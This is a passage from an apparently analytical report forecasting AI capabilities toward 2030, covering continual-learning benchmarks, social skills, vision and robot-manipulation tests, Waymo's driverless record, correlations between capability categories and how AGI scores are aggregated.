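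(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ).

In most current agents, the weights θ stay fixed during use and only the state *s* changes. The main disagreement about memory in 2030 is whether changing *s* alone will be enough.

### What the tests of continual learning found

In one task that Asawa and colleagues designed, an AI agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have cryptic names. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. An agent that works out early how the database stores prices can answer later questions much faster. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

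Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the largest gain over all six kinds of task, 25.4%, by keeping its full history. Most systems built to manage memory did worse. One of them, ACE, cost about $63 per run, more than any other system, and gained 8.6%. Systems often failed because they formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. Some also learned well within one version of a task but lost the benefit when the version changed.

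The results differed greatly by task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, achieved 65.1% of the possible gain in sales forecasting. In a task based on medical studies, the system that performed best overall showed almost no learning, although experts had confirmed that there was something to learn.

More capable models didn't always learn more from experience. Google's flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. This kind of learning may therefore not improve along with general ability in future models.

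*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one job, such as maintaining a chip design, and later assignments draw on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even though it could revise each failed assignment once after feedback.

The first figure understates how often the agent passed the assignments it attempted, because failing one assignment forfeits the rest of that series. The percentages correspond to 286 passes and 28 completed series. The other 92 series each ended in one failure, so the agent passed 286 of the 378 assignments it attempted, or about 76%.

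A very capable agent might pass without remembering anything, so a pass rate doesn't measure learning. Feedback and a second attempt raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems, but some of that gain may come from trying twice. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) is better suited to measuring learning. Agents work through five streams of 100 tasks, once in sequence with a growing collection of skills and once with each task on its own. The difference between the two runs measures the effect of experience.

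### Gradual improvement or a new method

The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed were unsure how far better workarounds could make up for AI's weak memory, or whether anyone would find a new method.

The workarounds may keep improving until the difference between them and continual learning no longer matters. Context windows would grow, models would get better at finding the relevant part, and automatic retraining every few weeks would move the most useful notes into the parameters. Progress would look like a smooth curve, with no identifiable day on which AI began to learn continually.

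The other view is that notes and long context windows will level off because they don't change how the model works, just as keeping careful notes about the violin doesn't teach a person to play it. On this view, AI needs a way to update its parameters safely during use, and progress will look flat until someone finds one, which could happen next year or in 2045.

The two views lead to quite different scores for knowledge, learning and memory, which the OECD put at 3 in 2024:

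| What happens by 2030 | Likely score | OECD scenario that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Workarounds come close to continual learning | 4 | Progress continues |
| Workarounds level off and no new method arrives | 3 | Forgetful AI |
| A new method arrives and works well | 5 | Progress accelerates |

Someone who expects gradual improvement can reasonably project a 4 and debate whether it comes a year earlier or later. But if they think a new method is necessary, they would give most of the probability to 3 and 5. Suppose, for illustration, that such a method has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it arrives in the three and a half years before mid-2030 is 1 − 0.9³·⁵, or 31%. If developers then need a year to turn it into a working product, the chance of having that product by mid-2030 is 23%.

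Averaging 3 and 5 to get 4 would be a mistake even if the levels were evenly spaced, because 4 is the least likely result on the second view. Forecasters who are unsure which view is right would do better to publish a separate probability for each level.

The test results don't settle the matter. Keeping a full history clearly helps, especially in repetitive work such as sales forecasting, which supports the gradual view. The poor results of purpose-built memory systems, and the trouble agents had when a task changed, count against it. Asawa and colleagues tested only systems with fixed parameters, mostly on sequences of a few dozen tasks, so they have no evidence on how well a method that updates the model would work or on what happens after a year in a job. The gradual view would become much more convincing if gains on the same benchmark rose steadily over the next few model generations.

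What counts as a 4 is also somewhat debatable. The OECD says systems in 2024 fell short of it because they lacked abilities such as learning incrementally from interaction with the world. An agent that updates its notes after every task arguably does this already, though not reliably. The score could therefore rise without any new method if experts become more willing to accept notes as learning.

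### Social interaction

AI's social skills are strongest in short text conversations. In one experiment that Hobbs and colleagues review, GPT-4.5 convinced people it was human more often than real people did. Other studies found that GPT-4 matched people at recognising emotions from images and text, and Gemini 1.5 Pro surpassed them at identifying what people were thinking or feeling in videos of everyday situations.

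Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, is more fragile in GPT-4 than its accurate answers on standard tests suggest. In one such test, a woman puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, someone else moves it, and the model must say where she will look for it. In one experiment, slight changes to the task pushed GPT-4's performance below chance. Guessing would have produced a score of about chance, so the lower score suggests that GPT-4 kept giving the familiar answer after the changes had made it wrong.

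These studies tested models from 2023 to early 2025, and newer models have far surpassed them in other areas. The results are a reasonable guide to which social skills are harder, but a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

To interact with people in person, a system has to combine words, tone of voice, facial expressions and background knowledge, and respond in time. In one test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash could combine such cues, but less well than people. The test required only that they interpret a scene. To take part in one, a system must also speak at the right moment, and a robot must stand at the right distance and move without alarming people.

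Hobbs and colleagues think that AI at roughly the level of 2025 can't contribute smoothly to a conversation among several people, who have to adapt to it instead, but they give no score for this. Their judgement is plausible, since a group conversation has no clear turns and a remark may be meant for only one person. But unless someone runs the same test repeatedly, a forecaster can't tell whether AI is a year or a decade away from being able to chair a meeting.

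There is so little evidence on relationships over time that two OECD publications seem to disagree about it. The OECD's 2025 overview gives GPT-4o a 2 for social interaction because of its strong social memory. Hobbs and colleagues, citing OECD work from the same year, list social memory as an area where AI lags significantly. The most likely explanation is that the first judgement refers to memory within a conversation and the second to memory over weeks or months, but neither publication makes this distinction.

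The obstacles also differ. Hobbs and colleagues attribute some of the social weaknesses to a shortage of good training data, which companies could collect gradually. Other weaknesses, such as the lack of a lasting memory of people and a stable identity, may require changes in how AI systems work, so they depend on the same open question as memory in general. In-person interaction also requires better robots. One score for 2030 can't represent all of these, so a forecaster could usefully give separate estimates for private text conversations, long relationships, groups and meetings in person.

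Private conversation with AI already matters, however its other abilities develop. Many people find talking to AI rewarding and turn to it for support, despite its low social score. A school or health ministry that waited for that score to reach 4 before considering AI companions would be late, because its pupils and patients already use them.

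## Projecting vision, physical manipulation and robotics

GPT-6 Astra can read the text in a photograph about as accurately as a person, but it miscounts objects that anyone could count. A robot needs reliable vision, but it also has to judge distances, grip things without crushing them and recover when something slips. Vision therefore needs its own timeline, faster than those for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

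### What AI sees well and badly

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared Astra and five other leading general-purpose models on 55 vision benchmarks. These are some of Astra's scores where a human score was available:

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
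| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognising what is in an image | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The lower scores partly reflect the choice of tests, since Rasheed and colleagues favoured benchmarks that still gave leading models trouble.

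Astra was better at interpreting a scene than at measuring it. When it reconstructed a scene in 3D from several pictures, its error was about 2.3 times that of a specialised system. A robot reaching for a cup needs to know whether it is 40 or 43 centimetres away, even though that precision isn't needed to describe the kitchen. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) also found that models recovered the layout of objects better than the actual distances, in all 54 combinations of model and scene type it tested. Astra came first overall, but reached its goal in only 30.3% of navigation episodes. It succeeded 78% of the time on the navigation test that Rasheed and colleagues used, so neither figure is a good general measure of how well AI can navigate.

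The counting scores vary even more. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Astra scored 65.6% overall and 27.5% on counting, even though a model got credit if any of its three attempts was right. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the 27.5% doesn't measure Astra's accuracy on counting in general. It does show that some counting that people find easy is still hard for AI. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 10.7% on the same counting questions, so the benchmark can also show progress between models.

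Models from late 2025 did worse than young children on some basic visual tasks. In *KidVis* (2026), children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 and GPT-5 scored 67.3. In *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% of questions correctly, compared with 94.1% for adults. It did especially badly at following one line through a tangle of others, scoring 13.2% compared with 89.5% for adults. Astra has since done much better than Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at spatial reasoning, so the gap has probably narrowed, though those results come from different tests.

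The OECD put vision at level 3 in 2024. Level 4 requires systems to cope with large changes in lighting and appearance, and to improve from their own feedback. Faster progress on image benchmarks makes the first requirement look achievable well before 2030, but these benchmarks use separate images, so they don't measure whether a system improves from feedback. Reaching level 4, as vision does in the scenario where progress continues, may therefore depend more on continual learning than on better image recognition.

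### How a robot turns pictures into movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, and produces a robot's movements. Developers usually build it on a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect pictures with words, as *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes. Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put a marker in a holder. A typical VLA model works like this:

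1. Cameras photograph the scene, often with one camera beside the robot and another on its wrist. The model divides each picture into small patches and converts them into numbers.
2. The model converts the words of the instruction into numbers too. Many models also take in the current angles of the robot's joints.
3. The network processes all of this together, which lets it link the word "marker" to the right part of the picture.
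4. It produces a target position for each joint. A Franka arm, a common research robot, needs eight numbers, one for each of its seven joints and one for the gripper. Some models produce these numbers one at a time, much as a language model produces words. Others have a separate component for generating smooth movements.
5. The arm carries out a short series of movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats until the task ends.

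The model learns the movements from demonstrations. A person controls the robot remotely, for example with a virtual-reality headset or a second arm that the robot copies, while a computer records the images and movements. In the simplest version of the training, developers adjust the model to maximise

Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *ℓ*),

where *o*ₜ is what the cameras show at moment *t*, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a*ₜ is the movement the person made, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that movement. The model therefore learns to move as the person did, which isn't quite the same as learning to finish the job. If the gripper drifts two centimetres off course, the next pictures may look unlike anything in the demonstrations, and the model's next movement may be worse still. This helps explain why such robots are usually more sensitive to a moved camera or a different starting position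 than to new lighting or a new background.

General-purpose models can also control robots without this training. In *MotorMind* (2026), for example, a vision-language model directs a robot using a set of simple movements that the researchers provide. The model can apply its existing knowledge of kitchens or tools, but it may be slow. When *MESA* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol with two simulated arms, the model's response time was typically 13 times the robot's own running time, so ten seconds of movement would involve more than two minutes of waiting.

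### Tests on real robots in unfamiliar places

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five VLA models and three general-purpose models on real robots in September and October 2026. The sites included homes, offices, libraries, parks and factories. In the study's Open Track, a local evaluator made up a task with whatever objects were available, and two anonymous models attempted it one after the other. None of the models had trained for the task. The researchers ran 5,699 of these comparisons at 124 sites.

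The tasks fell into six groups: picking up and placing, stacking, opening and closing, turning objects the right way up, handling soft materials, and using tools. No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any group. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

Because evaluators chose their own tasks, a model could look good simply by getting easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this by estimating each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, *b*, together:

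probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. If both models fail, the task's estimated difficulty rises. This method could eventually let forecasters compare robots across years without recreating thousands of cluttered rooms, which nobody can do. As long as some robots or well-understood tasks appear in both years, the other tasks can change.

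The general-purpose models did surprisingly well against the VLA models. In 901 direct comparisons, they got further with the task 394 times and the VLA models got further 265 times, with 242 ties, though the model that got further often still failed the task. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra made 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points more progress than the VLA models they faced, while xAI's Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

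Nguyen and colleagues also tested the VLA models on tasks the models had trained on. For each of 20 tasks, every model learned from the same 100 demonstrations, which people had recorded at the test site with the same type of robot. Each model then had 25 attempts. The table gives the best model's average on each robot.

| Robot | Examples of tasks | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | Stacking bowls, standing up a bottle | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
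| Franka, a research arm | Closing a laptop, putting a towel in a basket | π0.5 | 84.0% |
| Bimanual-YAM, a pair of arms | Sweeping with a dustpan, stacking cups | π0.5 | 93.6% |
| Unitree G1, a walking humanoid | Tasks that combine walking and handling | None | 0% |

These results come from familiar settings and the tasks differ from the Open Track's, so the higher rates don't measure the benefit of training exactly. But they suggest that a factory that can record its own demonstrations may get useful robots years before a household that can't. Even with training, a model's success on one task was a poor guide to its success on another. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never got the marker into its holder, while MolmoAct2 put the marker away 88% of the time but never opened the drawer.

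An earlier project, RoboArena (2025), used the same kind of comparison at seven academic institutions, but with only one type of robot. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its 612 comparisons produced more accurate rankings than conventional testing at a single site. The robot that performs best in one laboratory may therefore not perform best elsewhere.

Companies report much better results. Figure's reported success rate of 56% on chores in 30 new homes is more than four times the highest rate for any group of tasks in the Open Track. Some of the difference may come from Figure's robots, but Figure also chose the chores, whereas the Open Track's evaluators could ask for anything that seemed feasible. For forecasters, Figure's result is evidence of what a robot can do after developers have prepared it for a few known jobs, while the Open Track is a better guide to what it can do when somebody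 asks for something new.

### Why robots improve more slowly

The shortage of data is probably the most important reason. Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, but nobody had a similar reason to record the forces and joint angles involved in washing dishes. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a leading language model, and argued that no comparable data exists for robots.

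Data from one robot is also only partly useful for another. A movement is described by six numbers for the SO-101 and 14 for the Bimanual-YAM, and their cameras are in different places. Pooling demonstrations from several types of robot can help, but according to *MotorMind*, developers still often have to record new demonstrations when a robot faces a new task or has a different body.

Larger models alone don't seem to solve this. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 VLA models and found that they did poorly on new versions of the kinds of task they had trained on, and that the larger models had no consistent advantage. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found that, without specific training, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and that models with different designs tended to fail in the same ways. Similar training data could explain these shared failures, although three of the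 five models belonged to one family.

Robots are also limited by their hardware and sense of touch. People can feel how firmly to hold an egg and when a lid has clicked shut, but the robots in *RoboColosseum* relied on cameras. When MolmoAct2 tried to close a laptop, it brought the lid almost all the way down in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven. Touch sensors might have helped, but so might better training. The simple two-fingered grippers on many research robots are a firmer limit. The OECD expects even a level 3 robot to have trouble quickly turning an object within its hand, and a gripper that can only open and close is unlikely to manage this however good its software becomes.

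Household work also demands high reliability, because a robot can't undo a broken plate the way a chatbot can rewrite a bad paragraph. If a robot has a 98% chance of handling each dish safely, its chance of unloading 40 dishes without an accident is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. At 99.9% per dish, the chance is 96%.

Proving such reliability takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive successful attempts, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If each attempt takes three minutes, including putting everything back in place, the test takes 150 hours, and a major change to the software would mean starting again. Most studies use far fewer attempts. With 25 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is ten percentage points, so a real improvement from one year to the next could easily go undetected.

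Slow trials hold back training as well as testing. A language model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times at little risk. Nguyen and colleagues had up to 30 full-time operators, but the Open Track produced only about 280 robot runs a day. They stopped one model after a single attempt at a drawer because continuing was unsafe.

### Where simulation misleads

*X2Real* (2026) treats simulation as a partial remedy for the small number of real robots and places to test them. A computer can run many virtual robots at once and reset a room instantly. It can also check whether a block has reached a box, which makes a physical task more like a checkable task.

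A simulated cup may not slide, bend or reflect light the way a real one does. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists an 84.7% success rate for a model called World Pilot on a simulated benchmark that varies the lighting, camera, layout and robot. No model came close to that on real robots in the Open Track. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the gap between simulation and reality, but it is a good reason not to use the simulated score as a forecast.

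The gap also exists in the other direction, from real robots to simulation. *MESA* tested three VLA models, all trained on real robots, in a simulator without further training. They completed between 0.23% and 1.77% of the intermediate steps in its tasks. Adjusting the simulated controls to match the real robot more closely made no noticeable difference. A model can evidently fit its training environment so closely that it barely works in a slightly different one.

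The OECD's scenarios allow for this gap. The simulated arm's horizon in 2030 is 20 times longer if progress slows than if it stalls, but physical manipulation is at level 2 in both scenarios. If progress continues, the arm's horizon is two days and physical manipulation is at level 3, which stands for tasks such as setting a table. Someone who saw only the horizon might imagine a robot that could look after a house for a weekend.

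Hobbs and colleagues describe this split in the slowing scenario, where AI handles long, complex physical tasks in simulation but struggles with them in the real world. The simulated trend may still be useful for predicting how well developers can train robots. Predicting what robots will do in homes also requires knowing how much of each simulated gain carries over to real robots, which no one has measured over several years.

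### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer match an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us although they are extremely complicated. Abstract reasoning is much newer and seems harder to us than it is.

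Much of the current evidence fits Moravec's paradox. AI can solve research-level mathematics, but none of five VLA models, given 100 demonstrations per task, could get a humanoid to complete any of its five tasks. The results from children's vision tests also fit, but they are weaker evidence. Their designers choose tasks that children or ordinary adults find easy, and HumanSightBench also removes questions that AI finds easy. A test built this way is bound to produce results that look like the paradox. The Open Track is a fairer check because its evaluators weren't looking for that contrast.

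Other results fit the paradox less well. AI now matches humans at reading text in photographs, which is a perception task. Hobbs and colleagues also report that a specialised robot can compete with intermediate players at table tennis, which requires fast sight and movement. In the Open Track, human ratings of difficulty matched the robots' results quite closely, even though the paradox suggests that people are poor judges of which tasks will be hard for machines. However, the evaluators recorded these ratings alongside the results, so watching a robot fail may have made a task seem harder.

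Moravec's paradox still roughly describes AI in 2026, but his explanation isn't the only possible one. AI may be good at mathematics and bad at housework mainly because it has far more data on mathematics. If Moravec is right that physical skills are inherently more complex, they should lag almost everywhere, but if the problem is mostly data, they should improve quickly wherever a company can record enough experience. Driving is the best place to look for such improvement.

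### What driverless cars show

Alphabet's Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, and they cover five cities.

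The service is also well past the demonstration stage. It operated in 14 cities in September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state regulator data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month. Nationally, Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Much of this tenfold increase comes from adding cars and cities, so it doesn't mean that the cars' driving ability improved tenfold.

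Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered a construction zone. The next day, one tried to get around police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The department said the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and posed an immediate threat to public safety. Waymo then restricted freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

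A car can therefore have a much better average safety record than human drivers and still mishandle a scene that most of them would understand at once. The question of when cars will drive themselves has at least two answers, because they already do so commercially in selected cities but can't yet cope with everything a human driver can. The OECD's slow trend for driving, which is based on Tesla's software, is a poor guide to either commercial service or human-level driving.

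Waymo's progress supports the view that large amounts of real experience can overcome much of the physical lag. But driving is easier than housework in that a car has only a few controls and mostly needs to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to touch almost everything it works with. Waymo also prepares for new cities by having human drivers map them. And success took a long time, since Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009.

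### A sudden rise or a long lag

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, expects rapid progress. In 2025 he gave 2030 as his median estimate for when robots could run a household on their own. He expects robots to improve through use once they can do real work, because that work will produce the data they need.

Such a rise could be sudden. A company that employs 500 people to record demonstrations for eight hours a day collects 4,000 hours of data daily, while 10,000 robots working the same hours would collect 80,000. But customers won't buy 10,000 robots until the robots are useful, so data could remain scarce for years and then become plentiful within months. Recordings of failed attempts would be less valuable than good demonstrations, at least until developers find better ways to learn from them.

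Hobbs and colleagues don't predict a sudden rise, but they identify two developments that could cause one. Robot parts are getting cheaper, which lets more people experiment and collect data. Knowledge from large models that combine vision, language and some understanding of how the physical world behaves may also transfer to robots. The Open Track results support the second idea, because two general-purpose models outperformed the VLA models they faced. But the results also show that this transfer is limited so far, since robots didn't reliably open a drawer even when the model's plan was correct.

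Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects a long lag. He argued in 2025 that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from videos of people, because videos don't record touch and developers have no large collection of touch data. Goldberg also doubts that data will arrive quickly enough, and recommends first making robots useful with conventional engineering so that they can collect data as they work. His advice suggests that the two sides partly agree about how robots will improve. They disagree mainly about how soon robots will be useful enough to start collecting data this way.

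Both Levine and Brooks have commercial interests. Levine's company makes π0.5, which had the best results on two of the four robots in *RoboColosseum*, and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots instead of humanoids. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed lean towards the slower view.

The Open Track results give a rough idea of the pace each view requires. Suppose a robot must succeed 90% of the time to be useful. For the easier tasks, where the success rate is now 30.7%, the odds of success would have to rise about twentyfold, which means doubling every ten months to get there by mid-2030. For the hardest tasks, where the success rate is 0.4%, the odds would have to rise more than 2,000-fold, doubling about every four months.

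No one has run the test twice, so there is no trend to compare with these rates, and the evaluators' difficulty ratings don't correspond to OECD levels. But doubling every ten months doesn't seem extraordinary, given that AI's odds on FrontierMath rose about twelvefold in a year. Level 3 is therefore a reasonable central guess for manipulation in 2030, in line with the continuing scenario and the "Simple Robots" variant. Level 4 would probably require a sudden rise like the one Levine expects. If touch and data remain as scarce as Brooks and Goldberg fear, manipulation could still be at level 2, as in "Digital-Only AI", even as factory robots become much better at the jobs they were trained for.

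## How progress in one category affects the others

In Forgetful AI, the OECD variant in which weak memory holds back two other categories, AI makes good progress in creativity, metacognition and vision. But longer context windows, stored facts and frequent retraining never add up to flexible learning. Hobbs and colleagues lower three scores by one level each, compared with the main continuing scenario:

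| Category | Progress continues | Forgetful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 4 | 3 |
| Social interaction | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 3 |

Some of this follows from overlapping definitions, since level 4 in problem solving includes learning from past experience. But some abilities would depend on others however the categories were defined. For example, an assistant that forgets what upset a client last month will handle that client badly this month.

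If these dependencies hold, more scores should probably fall. The variant's description mentions language abilities that depend on remembering context, yet language stays at 4. Vision also stays at 4, a level that requires systems to improve from their own feedback.

Memory is at level 3 in both the slowing scenario and Forgetful AI, but social interaction is at level 3 in the slowing scenario and level 2 in Forgetful AI. Memory probably improves within level 3 in the slowing scenario, enough to help AI keep a steadier persona. Whole-level scores are too coarse to show how much memory a given level of social skill needs.

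Forecasters could ask experts directly how progress in one category depends on progress in another. Suppose experts give memory a 50% chance of reaching level 4 by 2030. They give social interaction an 80% chance of reaching level 3 if memory gets there, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Social interaction then has a 50% chance overall, and the chance that both reach those levels is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Someone who saw only the two separate 50% forecasts might multiply them and get 25%.

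### Whether one factor explains the scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence, to explain this. If AI had a similar general factor, a forecaster could project that one quantity and use it to estimate progress in each category.

Researchers look for such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test scores on which systems differ most, then the mix that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three mixes accounted for about 97% of the variation among language models on a set of standard benchmarks. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which the paper interprets as general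 capability. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Those models predate the large gains from reasoning training, so the 97% figure may not apply to newer ones.

Later work also found a strong common factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single number per model predicted results on 39 benchmarks well. "Claudiness" is the second dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. A lower correlation within categories would be surprising, so the description may be a mistake, but both figures are high.

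Researchers disagree on the number of factors. In 2023 Ilić found only one, while Burnell and others found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number depends on which models and benchmarks they include.

Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks come out higher when the data span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Even a high correlation doesn't mean that two abilities improve by similar amounts. In an invented example, four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 5, 6, 7 and 8 in housework. The correlation is a perfect 1, although mathematics gains 60 points and housework gains three.

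A forecaster needs to know whether, if language is further ahead in 2030 than expected, memory is likely to be ahead too. Comparing models from the same period is a better guide to this than comparing scores over time, because scores that are all rising will correlate even if the categories are otherwise unrelated. Comparisons within a period show a less consistent pattern. For example, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but not in software engineering.

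These datasets seldom include robots, so they are very weak evidence about manipulation. Adding robots is hard in practice because Epoch AI puts its 41 benchmarks on one scale by comparing models that have taken several of them, and a model that outputs only joint movements can't take a mathematics test. General-purpose models that control robots could link robot benchmarks to the others, but the real-world robot tests in *RoboColosseum* included only three such models.

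The digital categories seem to share much of their progress, though probably less than the headline correlations suggest. Nobody knows how much of that progress the physical categories share.

### The chance that all nine categories arrive

A forecast that requires several abilities at once depends heavily on how strongly progress in each category is linked to progress in the others. Suppose each of the nine categories has a 50% chance of reaching level 4 by some date. The chance that all nine do so is about 0.2% if they progress independently, but 50% if they all reach it together or not at all.

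| Relationship between the categories | Chance that all nine reach level 4 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2% |
| Normally distributed, every pair correlated at 0.5 | 10% |
| Normally distributed, every pair correlated at 0.8 | 24% |
| All move as one | 50% |

The first figure is 0.5⁹, or 1 in 512. The 10% has a neat derivation. Write progress in category *i* as

*X*ᵢ = (*Z* + *E*ᵢ)/√2,

where *Z* is an influence that all the categories share and *E*ᵢ affects only category *i*. If these are independent standard normal variables, any two categories have a correlation of 0.5. Let a category reach level 4 when *X*ᵢ is above zero, which is the same as *Z* being greater than −*E*ᵢ. All nine then reach level 4 when *Z* is greater than all nine values of −*E*ᵢ. Those nine values and *Z* are ten draws from the same distribution, so *Z* has a one in ten chance of being the largest.

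By the same reasoning, *Z* is equally likely to have any rank, from largest to smallest. The number of categories that reach level 4 is therefore equally likely to be any number from zero to nine, so there is an 80% chance that some categories reach it and others don't. Uneven progress is the normal result in this example, whereas the OECD treats it as a set of variations on its main scenarios.

In practice, the categories won't all have the same chance of reaching the levels a scenario requires. However strongly they are linked, the chance that all of them do so can't be greater than the chance for the least likely one. If manipulation has a 10% chance of reaching level 4, the full set has at most a 10% chance.

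### Metaculus's combined question

One of the most widely quoted AGI forecasts has this structure. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, gives the criteria. A single system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges use text, images and audio to try to unmask it
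- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read, when equipped with suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer

The system must also be unified, so combining four specialised programs isn't enough. It should, for example, be able to name the parts and report its progress while it builds the car.

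In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,900 people had contributed. The median had been April 2030 in early 2025, and was April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026.

Knowledge and coding are probably no longer the main obstacles, given what the best models now do in mathematics and software. Suppose that by the end of 2030 the chances are 99% for the knowledge test, 97% for coding, 75% for the Turing test and 55% for the model-car robotics test. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting them all is about 40%. If they are as closely linked as possible, it is 55%, the same as for the robotics test alone. The knowledge test hardly affects the result in either case.

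A 50% chance of meeting every condition by November 2030 implies at least a 50% chance of meeting each one, including the model car. The published date therefore contains an implicit forecast about robots. Readers can't tell whether the date moved from 2033 to 2030 because forecasters became more optimistic about robots, the Turing test or both.

The robotic condition is also easier to meet than it sounds, because one successful demonstration is enough. A robot that succeeded in 1% of attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 tries, and the criteria don't require its developers to report the failures. The OECD, by contrast, requires consistent performance, so Metaculus could announce a general AI system while manipulation was still well short of human level.

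### Averages, minimums and the means between them

The knowledge condition requires an average of 90% across subjects and at least 75% in each. Strong subjects can therefore make up for weaker ones in the average, but not for any that score below 75%. Whether strengths should offset weaknesses in this way is central to a dispute over how to score progress towards AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally to reward breadth, then add up the points. GPT-5 scores 57% in total, despite scoring zero for storing new memories. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new between sessions, and doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent.

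Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns this objection into a formula. For *n* domain scores *s*ᵢ, the generalised mean is

*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*).

The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is lower still when the scores are uneven, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for *p* between −1 and 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24%.

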